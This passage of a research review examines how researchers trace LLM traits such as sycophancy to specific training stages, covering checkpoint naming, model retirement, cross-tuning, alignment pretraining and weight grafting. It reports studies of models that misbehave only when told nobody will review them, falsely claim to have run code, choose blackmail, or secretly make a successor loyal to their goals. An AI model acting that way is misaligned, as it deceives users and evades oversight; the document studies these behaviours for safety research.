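In the API, o1 had a third name, o1-2024-12-17. Its date is twelve days after the card's, and it matches neither checkpoint the card lists. Researchers can't tell from the names whether its weights differ from those of o1-dec5-release, so anyone who used the API and got a different score from OpenAI's couldn't rule out different weights as the cause.

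OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* is more precise. It distinguishes a near-final checkpoint from the launched one and uses "o3-mini" to mean the launched checkpoint unless it notes otherwise. OpenAI used the near-final checkpoint for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior, and for two persuasion tests with human participants. It used the launched checkpoint for all other tests. Readers can therefore judge which results the later training might have affected.

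The o3-mini card's comparison figures for models already in use, such as GPT-4o, came from their "latest versions". The card therefore identifies the o3-mini checkpoint in each comparison but not the checkpoint of the other model. If a later team found a smaller gap between o3-mini and GPT-4o, an update to GPT-4o might explain it.

### Withdrawn models

A precise name helps only while someone can still run the model. Providers of closed models retire old versions, and outsiders then lose all access to them. Michaelov and colleagues point out that both GPT-3.5 versions from the prime-number test are no longer available, so nobody can replicate research on them.

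OpenAI has set these shutdown dates for models that bear on questions of training stage or version:

| Model | Shutdown date |
|---|---|
| davinci, code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 | January 4, 2024, or earlier |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | February 17, 2026 |
| davinci-002, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 28, 2026 |
| o1, o3-mini | October 23, 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06, gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | January 14, 2027 |

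The first row includes every model in Conjecture's 2023 study of mode collapse, which compared fine-tuning with RLHF. Readers can still check the published figures and reasoning, but they can't run new prompts on the models. The study left open whether text-davinci-003's repetitive poetry was a form of collapse that the study's entropy measure missed. Settling this would take many poems from both assistants and their parent model, and nobody outside OpenAI can now generate them.

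A newer model can't replace the old ones here. The study depended on an unusual set of models, with two assistants trained differently from the same parent, which outsiders could also use. The entropy measurements also required token probabilities, which the API no longer returns for every model. It returns none for GPT-6 Astra, for example. Researchers could estimate how often GPT-6 Astra picks each number by repeating the prompt many times, but this would take far more queries and would still test a different model.

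OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months' notice for specialized variants, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. It announced GPT-4o's October 14, 2026 shutdown only three months ahead. Fine-tuned versions shut down with their base model, so alignment researchers who fine-tuned GPT-4o through the API will lose their models the same day. OpenAI says some customers may be able to keep access longer by paying for dedicated capacity. This could help a well-funded lab finish a project, but it doesn't let an independent team replicate the work years later.

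Michaelov and colleagues think a provider could reduce the problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and giving assurances on both points. They knew of no provider that did all of this. For closed models, they advise researchers to report the approximate version and test date, which at least helps readers recognize when not to expect the same behavior.

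Open weights make a lasting record possible but don't guarantee one, because an owner can replace or delete a repository. A commit identifier shows when files have changed, but it can't bring back deleted files. Michaelov and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers note where and when they downloaded a model and, if they have the resources, store a copy to share if the license allows.

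## Inferring the stage at which a trait arose

Researchers usually locate the origin of a trait by testing two checkpoints and crediting the difference to the training between them. Suppose a base model rarely refuses harmful requests and its instruct version usually does. The conclusion that post-training produced the refusals rests on five premises:

1. The trait is weak at checkpoint A and strong at checkpoint B.
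2. A and B lie on one lineage, and only stage S separates them.
3. A has had no training of the kind that S supplies.
4. The test measures the same thing at both checkpoints.
5. If a trait appears after S, then S created it and did not merely make it visible.

The two test scores are direct evidence only about premise 1. To assess premises 2 and 3, researchers need the training history, but they often have only a checkpoint's name.

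### The first four premises

A low score at checkpoint A may only mean that the test used the wrong prompts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, sometimes claims to have run code that it has no means of running. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) found no sign of this on its test prompts. Another team had found it only through a large automated search for prompts. A test can also miss a rare trait by chance. If a model shows a trait in one response out of 1,000, a test with 100 responses misses it about 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3,000 responses.

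Training is also partly random. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) describes experiments that applied the same reinforcement learning to checkpoints from successive points in pre-training. Two runs from the 4-billion-token checkpoint, with different random seeds, had nearly identical reward curves during training but diverged on the test. If a team had done only one run, its conclusion about reinforcement learning would have depended on the seed. More prompts and more runs reduce both problems, and premise 1 usually still holds as the narrower claim that A rarely shows the trait on the prompts tested.

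Premise 2 fails when a paper doesn't state the parent model and readers guess wrong, as they did with text-davinci-002. The word "instruct" causes a different failure because it often covers SFT, preference optimization and reinforcement learning together. S is then several stages, and readers can't tell from the comparison which of them mattered.

Published intermediate checkpoints, like those of Olmo 3, address both complaints. But each stage starts from the model the earlier stages produced, and *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that a single sequence can't separate a stage's own effect from inherited effects. The study therefore compares five paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. Stages before the last normally used balanced data, so most models entered the last stage with no strong preference for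 either of the groups whose values the study compared. Having both orders lets researchers check whether DPO has the same effect after GRPO, whereas a developer's released checkpoints cover only one order.

Instruction data in a "base" model violates premise 3. The dispute over refusals in base models was about this problem, and agent behavior now raises it too. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tracks a model through successive stages of pre-training on real software-repair tasks. At the third stage, the developers introduced longer inputs and trajectories, which are records of an agent working through a task. The model then edited source files on its own in 43% of runs, tested its changes in 66% and solved the task in 27%, before any post-training. Because the developers made both changes at once, the rise can't be attributed to the trajectories alone.

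A defender of the usual argument can weaken premise 3 and argue that if a chat model refuses more harmful requests than its base model, post-training accounts for the increase, whatever data the base model was trained on. This supports the claim that post-training strengthened refusal, but not the claim that refusal first arose during post-training.

Premise 4 fails most easily when researchers apply a chat template to a base model. The template alone can change the score drastically, as it did with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Using the template only for the assistant doesn't solve the problem, because the two checkpoints then receive different prompts.

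The problem also occurs between two finished models. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, measured whether models consider things real by asking questions such as "Is it real or fictional?" and comparing the probabilities of the two answers. On average, the final Olmo 3 Think model rated real people and things, such as Marie Curie and penicillin, 77% likely to be real, while the Instruct model rated them 94% likely. The researchers suspected that the chat format and reasoning markers caused the gap, and they drew conclusions only from comparisons within one checkpoint. They also checked the method, because the two answer words together often received less than 5% of the probability. When they let the models answer freely and had another model classify the replies, the results correlated at 0.97 with the original ones.

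Another solution is to teach every checkpoint the test format. The study of value preferences always starts with SFT because the model must learn to answer with an option number. This makes the later checkpoints comparable, but the earliest checkpoint researchers can test has already been through SFT.

### Creating, amplifying and eliciting

Even if the first four premises hold, S may have amplified, elicited or created the trait. S amplified it if A already showed the trait on ordinary prompts and B shows it more often. S elicited it if A showed the trait only under special conditions, such as unusual prompts, very many samples or a little extra training. S created it if A could not, in practice, produce the trait under any of these conditions.

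Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, make only one distinction, between behaviors inside and outside a model's "accessible support". This is the set of behaviors the model can produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Their "elicitation" covers both amplifying and eliciting. The budget is necessary because a language model gives almost every possible text some probability above zero, so asking whether a behavior is possible at all would rule out almost nothing.

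They also show why a sudden, large change is poor evidence of creation. When training maximizes a reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, the ideal policy satisfies

log(π(a)/π(b)) = log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β

for any two responses a and b to the same prompt. Suppose a is 1,000 times less likely than b under the reference, and β is 0.1. Response a overtakes b once its reward is higher by 0.1 × log 1,000, or about 0.69. If its reward is higher by 1, it becomes 22 times as likely as b. A trait that ordinary testing would almost never have found is now the usual response, although training has only changed the weighting of responses the model could already give.

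Li and Liu's framework suggests sampling A many times. If the trait appears, S did not create it. If it doesn't, more samples might still reveal it, and Li and Liu acknowledge that accessible support has no unique estimator. A claim that S created the trait therefore needs to state how extensively the researchers sampled A.

Repeated sampling can also miss the contribution of an earlier stage. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), a first round of fine-tuning, called formation, left two behaviors at or near zero. The researchers then trained the model on one of them, for example by fine-tuning it on 1,000 differently worded answers naming the owl as its favorite animal. Both behaviors increased. In a model that had skipped formation, the same training increased only the targeted behavior. Someone who tested the model before and after the second round would see near-zero scores at A and credit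 the other behavior to that round, even though it needed both rounds. This is the best counterexample to premise 5, because better testing of the behavior at A would not have corrected the inference.

How quickly a model learns can help identify the stage at which a trait arose. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) formally defines teaching and eliciting in fine-tuning, and experiments with facts suggest that the difference is measurable. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tested how models learn the identifiers of medical terms and reported that the best predictor of fast learning was knowledge the model already had but couldn't reliably produce.

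Kane and colleagues apply this idea to behavior. They fine-tune a model on open examples of a trait but update only a random fraction p of the trainable weights, and then calculate

R = (trait score after training the fraction p) / (trait score after training all of them).

With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for Qwen3.6's false claims about running code. It was 0.00 for lashing out at the user and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that the prompt search had not found in this model. In a more controlled test, the researchers built five models that misbehaved only when told nobody would review their answers. Ten standard attacks failed to distinguish these models from harmless controls, but limited training distinguished each of the five from its control.

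The method needs comparisons because some behaviors are harder to learn than others. All five of the constructed models struggled to learn to leave tasks unfinished, including the one built to do so. The fraction of weights also has to be right, because a model learns nothing with too few and the difference between models disappears with all of them. Kane and colleagues tested finished models, so researchers who wanted to date a trait would have to repeat the procedure on successive checkpoints in a lineage. Fast learning at one checkpoint would show only that some earlier training had prepared the model to learn the trait.

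| Finding at checkpoint A | What S probably did |
|---|---|
| The trait appears on ordinary prompts | Amplified it |
| It appears only with searched prompts or very many samples | Elicited it |
| It never appears, but the model learns it faster than comparable traits | Elicited it, or completed what an earlier stage began |
| It never appears, and the model learns it no faster than comparable traits | Created it, as far as the search went |

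### Swapping the instruction data

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by changing one part of training and repeating the rest. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used this approach to study cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. A 2024 study led by Itzhak had found stronger biases in instruction-tuned models than in their pretrained counterparts, which suggested that instruction tuning was the source.

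Their method, cross-tuning, needs two pretrained models and two instruction datasets. They used Ai2's OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B as the models, and Tülu 2 (a set of conversations) and Flan (a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks) as the datasets. They trained each model on each dataset with three random seeds, which gives 12 fine-tuned models. Models that share a dataset should have similar biases if the biases come from the instruction data, while models that share a pretrained parent should have similar biases if they come from pre-training.

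Itzhak and colleagues measured 32 biases. Each score is the difference between a model's answers with and without the biasing element in the prompt, scaled to run from −1 to 1. To compare the two groupings, they used measures such as the silhouette score,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is a model's average distance from the others in its group and b its average distance from the other group. A score near 1 means compact, separate groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap.

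| Models grouped by | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, scores for each scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| Instruction dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Chance | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Pre-training predicts the pattern of biases better, but 0.104 is still close to 0. In the one-score-per-bias comparison, models with the same pretrained parent were on average only about 11% closer together than models with different parents. The instruction dataset also had a statistically significant effect in the scenario-level comparison. These results support the paper's claim that pre-training matters more, but not its stronger claim that instruction tuning causes only minor adjustments.

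Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can miss pretraining's influence on a bias. On a test of whether prior beliefs distort judgments of valid arguments, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03 before fine-tuning, neither significantly different from zero. After their usual fine-tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the researchers swapped the datasets, most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive, so the direction of the bias seems to have depended on the pretrained model. Anyone who had only compared each base model with its usual tuned version would have concluded that the two datasets created opposite biases.

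Random seeds caused moderate variation, and some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. The averages over three seeds correlated at only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with the scores of the original fine-tuned models. This may be partly because the researchers, to save money, trained small adapters instead of all the weights and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so "pre-training" here includes the network's design as well as its data. The same grouping did appear among publicly available versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B whose makers had trained all the weights.

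Cross-tuning reuses existing models, so it requires no new pre-training. But the controlled experiment included no training beyond SFT and no models larger than 11 billion weights, so it provides little evidence about traits that a frontier model may acquire during large-scale reinforcement learning.

### Changing what pre-training says about AI

Itzhak and colleagues considered pre-training the same model on different data too expensive. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with models of 6.9 billion weights to test whether text about AI in the training data affects how a model behaves when told it is an AI assistant. Each model trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. One version had most discussion of AI filtered out. Two others had synthetic documents added, making up about 1% of the data, that showed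 AI systems behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One of the two was misaligned, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to the current model's goals. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the first results column but not those in the second.

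| Training data | Scenarios drawn from articles | Scenarios drawn from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The textbook results matter most because a model might simply have learned the answers to the article scenarios, each of which had an average of more than 2,800 documents about well-behaved AI. The benefit of those documents carried over to the textbook scenarios, but the harm from the documents about misaligned AI did not.

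The researchers then gave all four models the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on the aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time and the unfiltered model 34%. Since the post-training was identical, the gap must come from an earlier stage. But the model trained on misaligned documents was the worst at the base checkpoint and ended up better than the unfiltered one. Comparing only the base models would therefore give the wrong order for these two after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target.

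They also varied the training stage while keeping the type of data the same. Adding the aligned documents throughout training led to 13.2% misaligned choices after post-training. Adding a tenth as many in a short extra stage at the end of base training led to 15.2%. In the base models, late insertion had the larger effect. So the same trait can come from different stages, depending on when a developer adds the documents, and "this trait comes from pre-training" may be true only of one developer's schedule. Researchers studying a model trained with the late stage would also need to specify whether its "base" checkpoint came before or after that stage.

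Each training run took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, and the team trained each version only once. Training all four versions three times would take about 240,000 hours. The researchers varied the wording of the prompts, which shows how stable each model's answers are but not how much the results of a second training run would differ. Their models were too small for realistic agent tasks, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning, so the results may not hold for frontier models.

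### Moving a belief from one checkpoint to another

Nutter and colleagues looked for a way to test changes to early training without repeating everything that follows. They worked with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents until it treats their contents as true. Ideally, this training happens before post-training, but researchers usually train the finished assistant instead to avoid repeating post-training.

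Their alternative, grafting, trains on the base checkpoint and adds the resulting change in the weights, Δ, to the finished assistant:

θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base).

As the right-hand side shows, the method assumes that post-training is a fixed change that would have been the same if the base model had already held the new belief.

In their main experiments, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base rather than the official post-trained model, Qwen3-14B, because training the post-trained model directly damaged it in ways unrelated to the documents. Before training, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a fictional company, a 3% chance of being real. That rose to 53% with direct training and to 18% with grafting. A measure of how decisively the model preferred one thing to another fell from 65.3 to 33.4 with direct training and to 44.5 with grafting. If a model damaged like this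 starts lying about other subjects, researchers can't tell whether the new belief or the damage is responsible.

The team had another reason to start from the base model when testing whether grafting resembles real mid-training. The test required two models with identical post-training, only one of which had seen the documents beforehand. The official assistant would have differed from the treated model in its post-training as well as its exposure to the documents, so the team trained both versions from Qwen3-14B-Base and put both through its own post-training on 200,000 examples.

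Grafting passed this test only in part. It approximated the side effects of mid-training better than direct training did, but not the strength of the trait, a concern for animal welfare. The mid-trained model scored 46 out of 100 for expressing the trait, compared with 66 for the directly trained model, 72 for the grafted model and 29 for the control. Direct training reduced the score on a mathematics test to 3%, while the grafted model scored 65% and the mid-trained model 92%.

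A test on Nvidia's 120-billion-weight Nemotron Super shows that the fixed-change assumption leaves out how later training alters the effects of mid-training. Other researchers had mid-trained this model on documents about good values and reported that it then never resorted to blackmail in a test scenario, while a control did so 19% of the time. Nutter and colleagues found that after SFT and reinforcement learning, the rates were 32.5% for the mid-trained model and 45% for the control. The grafted model stayed at 0.2% because it received no training after the graft. The method can therefore indicate the direction in which documents push a model, but not how much of their effect survives post-training.

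The team also trained on the same documents at several checkpoints of Olmo 3 32B. Only the change learned before instruction tuning preserved the model's preferences. Grafting that change onto the final Instruct checkpoint didn't lower decisiveness, while changes learned at later stages lowered it by 17 to 29 points. Nutter and colleagues say the Instruct and Think branches start from the same mid-trained checkpoint, but according to Ettinger and colleagues, Instruct SFT starts from Think SFT, so the branches may share a round of SFT. This doesn't affect the contrast between training before and after instruction tuning, but it would matter to anyone who treated the two branches as independent confirmations.

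The paper's boldest claim about origins is that emergent misalignment doesn't depend on post-training. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, becomes misaligned on unrelated questions. Direct training produced misaligned answers 15.0% of the time. Grafting produced them 0.13% of the time at normal strength and 15.8% when the researchers tripled the weight change. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a model can learn the harmful change without post-training. The researchers measured misalignment only after adding that change to a post-trained assistant. They also used the assistant's chat template in training, because Qwen3-14B-Base has none.

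Of the three designs, grafting has been tested closest to frontier scale. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights, it avoided 61% of the loss in decisiveness that direct training caused, although this result covers only one behavior and one training run. Grafting takes a single fine-tuning run, and the same weight change works on later checkpoints. It requires the weights of both the base model and the assistant, so only the developer can use it on closed models.

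## Sycophancy: conflicting answers about its origin, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2026, different researchers traced sycophancy to pre-training, SFT or preference optimization. They tested different models and often meant different things by "sycophancy". They also used "base" and "pre-training" for checkpoints with different training histories, and the choice of checkpoint alone can reverse a result. In Olmo 3 7B, for example, post-training appears to either reduce or increase one form of sycophancy, depending on which checkpoint the comparison starts from.

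### Agreement at zero RLHF steps

The dispute began with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), in which Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic used language models to write tests for other language models. One test measures how often a model repeats a user's opinion. In each prompt, the user gives a short biography that includes an opinion, then asks a multiple-choice question on the same subject. One user, Alice, says she is a language-processing researcher from California who enjoys science fiction and disagrees with a criticism of her field, then asks whether the assistant agrees with it. The prompt ends with "Assistant:", so even a model without post-training will usually continue with an answer. Random guessing would match the user's opinion half the time.

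The paper's best-known plot shows how often models of several sizes agreed with the user on political questions after different amounts of RLHF. Larger models agreed more often, and RLHF made little difference. The large models already agreed at zero RLHF steps, where one reader put the largest model's rate at about 75%. Another reader noted that 1,000 steps changed the measure by less than 5%. Perez and colleagues described the zero-step models as pretrained. They thought the result was perhaps to be expected, because online discussions often take place between people with similar views.

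A researcher writing as nostalgebraist found the result startling, because nothing in the prompt tells a base model that this assistant shares the user's opinions. The researcher tested OpenAI's models on random samples of 200 to 400 of Anthropic's questions about language-processing research. The table gives the average probability of the answer that agrees with the user.

| Model | Training | Agreement |
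|---|---|---|
| curie | Smaller GPT-3 base model | 0.48 |
| davinci | GPT-3 base model | 0.49 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | SFT | 0.53 |
| code-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 base model | 0.57 |
| text-davinci-001 | FeedME | 0.60 |
| text-davinci-003 | PPO | 0.93 |
| text-davinci-002 | FeedME | 0.95 |

OpenAI's base models agreed with users little more often than chance, while text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 agreed almost always. Both assistants come from code-davinci-002, and their further training raised their scores by almost 0.4. The name of the training method doesn't predict the result. text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 both went through FeedME, OpenAI's fine-tuning on demonstrations and highly rated outputs, yet their scores differ by 0.35. text-davinci-003 was trained with PPO, but its score differs from text-davinci-002's by only 0.02. nostalgebraist suspected that OpenAI had used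 different human feedback data for the newer models.

### What "zero steps" meant

One possible explanation was that Anthropic's zero-step model had already learned to imitate an assistant. Perez and colleagues cited an earlier Anthropic paper for their training method, and in that paper RLHF started from a model prepared by context distillation. Context distillation fine-tunes a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. Anthropic's prompt contained fourteen conversations with an assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate. A model trained to imitate that assistant might agree with users before any RLHF. If the zero-step model had been through context distillation, calling it "pretrained" would have placed the origin of sycophancy one stage too early.

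nostalgebraist had already asked Ethan Perez, the paper's first author, about this. Perez replied that "there's no context distillation used in the paper (and none before RLHF)". The zero-step model was therefore a pretrained model, as the paper said. Perez agreed that one prompt format did not amount to bulletproof evidence, and that the paper could have attributed the behavior to the pretrained model together with the human-assistant prompt, rather than to the model alone. This matters because a base model continues a dialogue, and a different dialogue might lead it to write a less agreeable assistant.

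Another objection to the replication was that nostalgebraist had averaged the probability of the agreeing answer, whereas Perez and colleagues had counted the questions on which that answer was the more likely one. A model that assigns 55% to the agreeing answer on every question scores 55% by the first method and 100% by the second. One of the paper's authors thought the difference in method might explain the discrepancy, but when nostalgebraist rescored the models with the paper's method, the results hardly changed.

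The other objection was that the replication left out the words "I believe the best answer is", which followed "Assistant:" in Anthropic's published format. Adding them raised agreement from 53.7% to 56.7% for davinci and lowered it from 53.5% to 52.6% for davinci-002, a newer base model. OpenAI researcher Leo Gao also ran the test on the unreleased GPT-4 base model, which agreed 56.7% of the time. OpenAI's base models had therefore not become strongly sycophantic as they grew larger.

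The most likely remaining explanation is that the companies' base models really differed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study that found sycophancy in base versions of Google's PaLM with at least 62 billion weights. Differences in pre-training data could be responsible, but outsiders can't compare the data.

### The case against preference optimization

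Many researchers nevertheless came to see preference optimization as the main cause. In *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. They also analyzed human preference data and found that people often prefer well-written sycophantic responses, and that models trained on their judgments often score such responses higher. Preference optimization could therefore reward sycophancy, but these findings don't show how much sycophancy it adds to what a model has already learned.

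Yang and colleagues tested this on the stages of three open pipelines, using SycEval, ELEPHANT, and the opinion test from Perez and colleagues. In SycEval, a model answers a mathematical or medical question, and another model then writes rebuttals in favor of a wrong answer, some with invented citations. The score is the rate at which correct answers become incorrect. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in advice, such as giving emotional validation or accepting a questionable premise. All scores in the table are percentages.

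| Test | Model | Released base | SFT | Preference optimization | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
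| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the SFT checkpoint's score is at least 92% of the score after preference optimization. Preference optimization raised the score in four rows, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference optimization plays a secondary role.

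The 92% figure somewhat overstates the case, because 50% is neutral on the opinion test. Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint is 34.8 points above neutral, or 83% of the 42.0 points it reaches after preference optimization. Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint is 29.6 points above neutral, or 68% of the final model's 43.5. Most of Olmo 3's remaining increase came from the final RLVR stage, which Yang and colleagues treat as separate from preference optimization. Part of the reward in that stage was still a language model's rating of general chat responses, but Yang and colleagues didn't test whether that part caused the increase.

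"SFT" is also ambiguous. Yang and colleagues credit SFT with 8 points on the opinion test, but Olmo 3's Instruct SFT builds on its Think SFT, so those points come from two rounds of training.

For their second line of evidence, they found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates sycophantic answers from others, and measured how strongly samples of each training dataset activated it. SFT and preference examples had similar average scores in SmolLM3, and neither kind was consistently higher in the other two families. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples during SFT as during preference training, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were SFT datasets.

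These figures measure exposure, not influence. DPO learns from the difference between two responses, and the preferred response activated the direction more strongly on average in all three families. Human preferences may also have entered through the SFT data, since stronger assistants already trained with preference optimization wrote many of the examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this effect. Base models trained on web text from after 2023 have a similar problem, because the text includes ChatGPT conversations.

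### The checkpoint before mid-training

Yang and colleagues describe sycophancy as "largely established during pretraining and SFT". Their appendix gives the repository of each checkpoint, so readers can check what "pretraining" refers to. For Olmo 3, it refers to Olmo-3-1025-7B, the released base model. That model had already gone through mid-training, although the appendix lists only a "pre-training corpus" as its data. The study includes no earlier Olmo 3 checkpoint, so it can't show how much of the sycophancy came from pre-training alone.

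In SmolLM3, the reasoning stage of mid-training comes after the released base, so Yang and colleagues could test its effect separately. The SycEval score fell from 65.9% at the base to 24.5% after mid-training, then rose to 53.4% after SFT. The table above shows only the modest net decline from base to SFT. Opinion agreement rose, mostly during mid-training. Most of the scores can still fairly be described as "established by the end of SFT," but "established by the end of pre-training" does not hold for SmolLM3 and can't be tested with the Olmo 3 results.

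The prompt format may also have inflated the base models' SycEval scores. Base models without a chat template received a plain-text prompt that ended with "Revised Answer:" after the user's rebuttal, while models with a chat template received only the rebuttal. The words "Revised Answer" encourage a model to change its answer. If SmolLM3's mid-training checkpoint used a chat template, some of its 41-point drop may come from the change of prompt.

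Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested Olmo 3 checkpoints from before mid-training. Their study covers 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them from pre-training. In each trial, a user gives a short moral account, for instance of putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves so that every checkpoint has the same starting point. They run each account with both possible verdicts, "wrong" and "acceptable". The user then states an opinion, challenges the verdict without naming another, or makes a neutral remark, and the researchers measure the probability of each verdict in the assistant's next answer.

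They define two measures of yielding. Capitulation is

S = flip rate after an opposing opinion − flip rate after a neutral remark,

where a flip is a change from the first verdict. Subtracting the neutral rate matters because weak models often change their verdict without any pressure. Deference measures how far the answer follows the user's stated opinion, whatever the first verdict was:

δ = ¼ [P(W,W) + P(A,W) − P(W,A) − P(A,A)].

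P(r,u) is the probability that the model answers "wrong" when its first verdict was r and the user's opinion is u. Both r and u can be W ("wrong") or A ("acceptable"). A model that ignores the user scores 0, and one that always adopts the user's opinion scores 0.5.

Olmo 3 7B's capitulation was 0.24 at the end of pre-training and 0.59 after 2,000 steps of mid-training, which is about 4% of that stage, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The released base model scores 0.54. A study starting from that checkpoint would attribute its capitulation to "pre-training", though most of it appeared after pre-training had ended.

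The 35-point increase combines two changes. At the end of pre-training, the model abandoned its first verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark and 70% of the time after an opposing opinion. The published figures imply rates of about 32% and 91% after 2,000 steps. About 21 of the 35 points therefore come from the model abandoning its verdict more often after an opposing opinion. The other 14 come from it keeping its verdict more often after a neutral remark, which few people would call sycophancy.

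### Post-training's effect from two starting points

Huang and Cai's deference scores allow an exact comparison. The finished Olmo 3 7B Instruct scores 0.37. Measured from the end-of-pre-training checkpoint, the change is

0.37 − 0.21 = +0.16.

Measured from the released base, it is

0.37 − 0.42 = −0.05.

Two researchers could both subtract correctly and still disagree about whether training after pre-training made the model more or less deferential. The one who reports an increase would be including mid-training and long-context extension, which raised deference by 0.21, as well as post-training. The one who reports a decrease would be measuring post-training alone.

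| Measure | Final model | End of pre-training | Released base | Final score | Change from end of pre-training | Change from released base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference after a first verdict | Instruct | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.37 | +0.16 | −0.05 |
| Deference after a first verdict | Think | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.41 | +0.20 | −0.01 |
| Deference in a single message | Instruct | About 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.43 | About +0.10 | +0.01 |
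| Deference in a single message | Think | About 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.46 | About +0.13 | +0.04 |

The sign also changes for Think, but a difference of 0.01 is too small to interpret. In the single-message version, the user states an opinion along with the account, and the assistant has given no earlier verdict. The sign doesn't change there, and post-training raises deference from either starting point.

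Instruct's capitulation score shows the same reversal. Huang and Cai report that Instruct training lowered the score from the released base's 0.54 and Think training raised it, each by roughly 0.15 or less. Instruct's final score is therefore probably at least 0.39, below the released base's but well above the 0.24 at the end of pre-training. Think's final score is higher than those of both earlier checkpoints.

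An important limitation of the mid-training jump is that Huang and Cai observed it with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, because the early checkpoints failed a comprehension check with the chat template. Single-message deference barely moved during the same 2,000 steps, so mid-training may have mainly taught the model how to treat a user's reply in a conversation. Mid-training also added data other than instruction data, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. The confidence intervals cover variation between questions but not between training runs.

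Other lineages don't follow the same schedule, and no single training stage explains capitulation in all of these models. In Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, capitulation stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pre-training, although the data included instruction-style sources. SFT then raised it from 0.10 at the base to 0.27. K2-Horizon 3.7B, an open model from the developer IFM, already capitulated at its first published checkpoint and showed no sustained trend over the 53 checkpoints before post-training. Across 29 lineages, capitulation typically changed by 0.11 from released base to final model, rising in some and falling in others.

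### Yielding to a claim and yielding to pushback

The type of question can also change the result. Huang and Cai found that Instruct training reduced Olmo 3 7B's capitulation on the moral accounts but increased it on factual claims, from 0.39 at the released base to 0.50. In the 32B model, Instruct training reduced capitulation on factual claims as well, from 0.35 to 0.29. All of these comparisons start from the released base, so checkpoint names don't explain the different results.

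Yao and colleagues think much of the older disagreement comes from treating two behaviors as one. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages on four multiple-choice datasets. In one setting, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" appears before the question, and in the other, the user objects after the model has answered. The researchers ran every checkpoint in both a plain-text and a chat format to separate the effect of training from that of the prompt.

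For the first setting, they distinguish the strength of the claim's influence from how firmly the model held its answer. The gap is the model's initial preference for its own answer a over the suggested answer x:

gap = log p(a) − log p(x).

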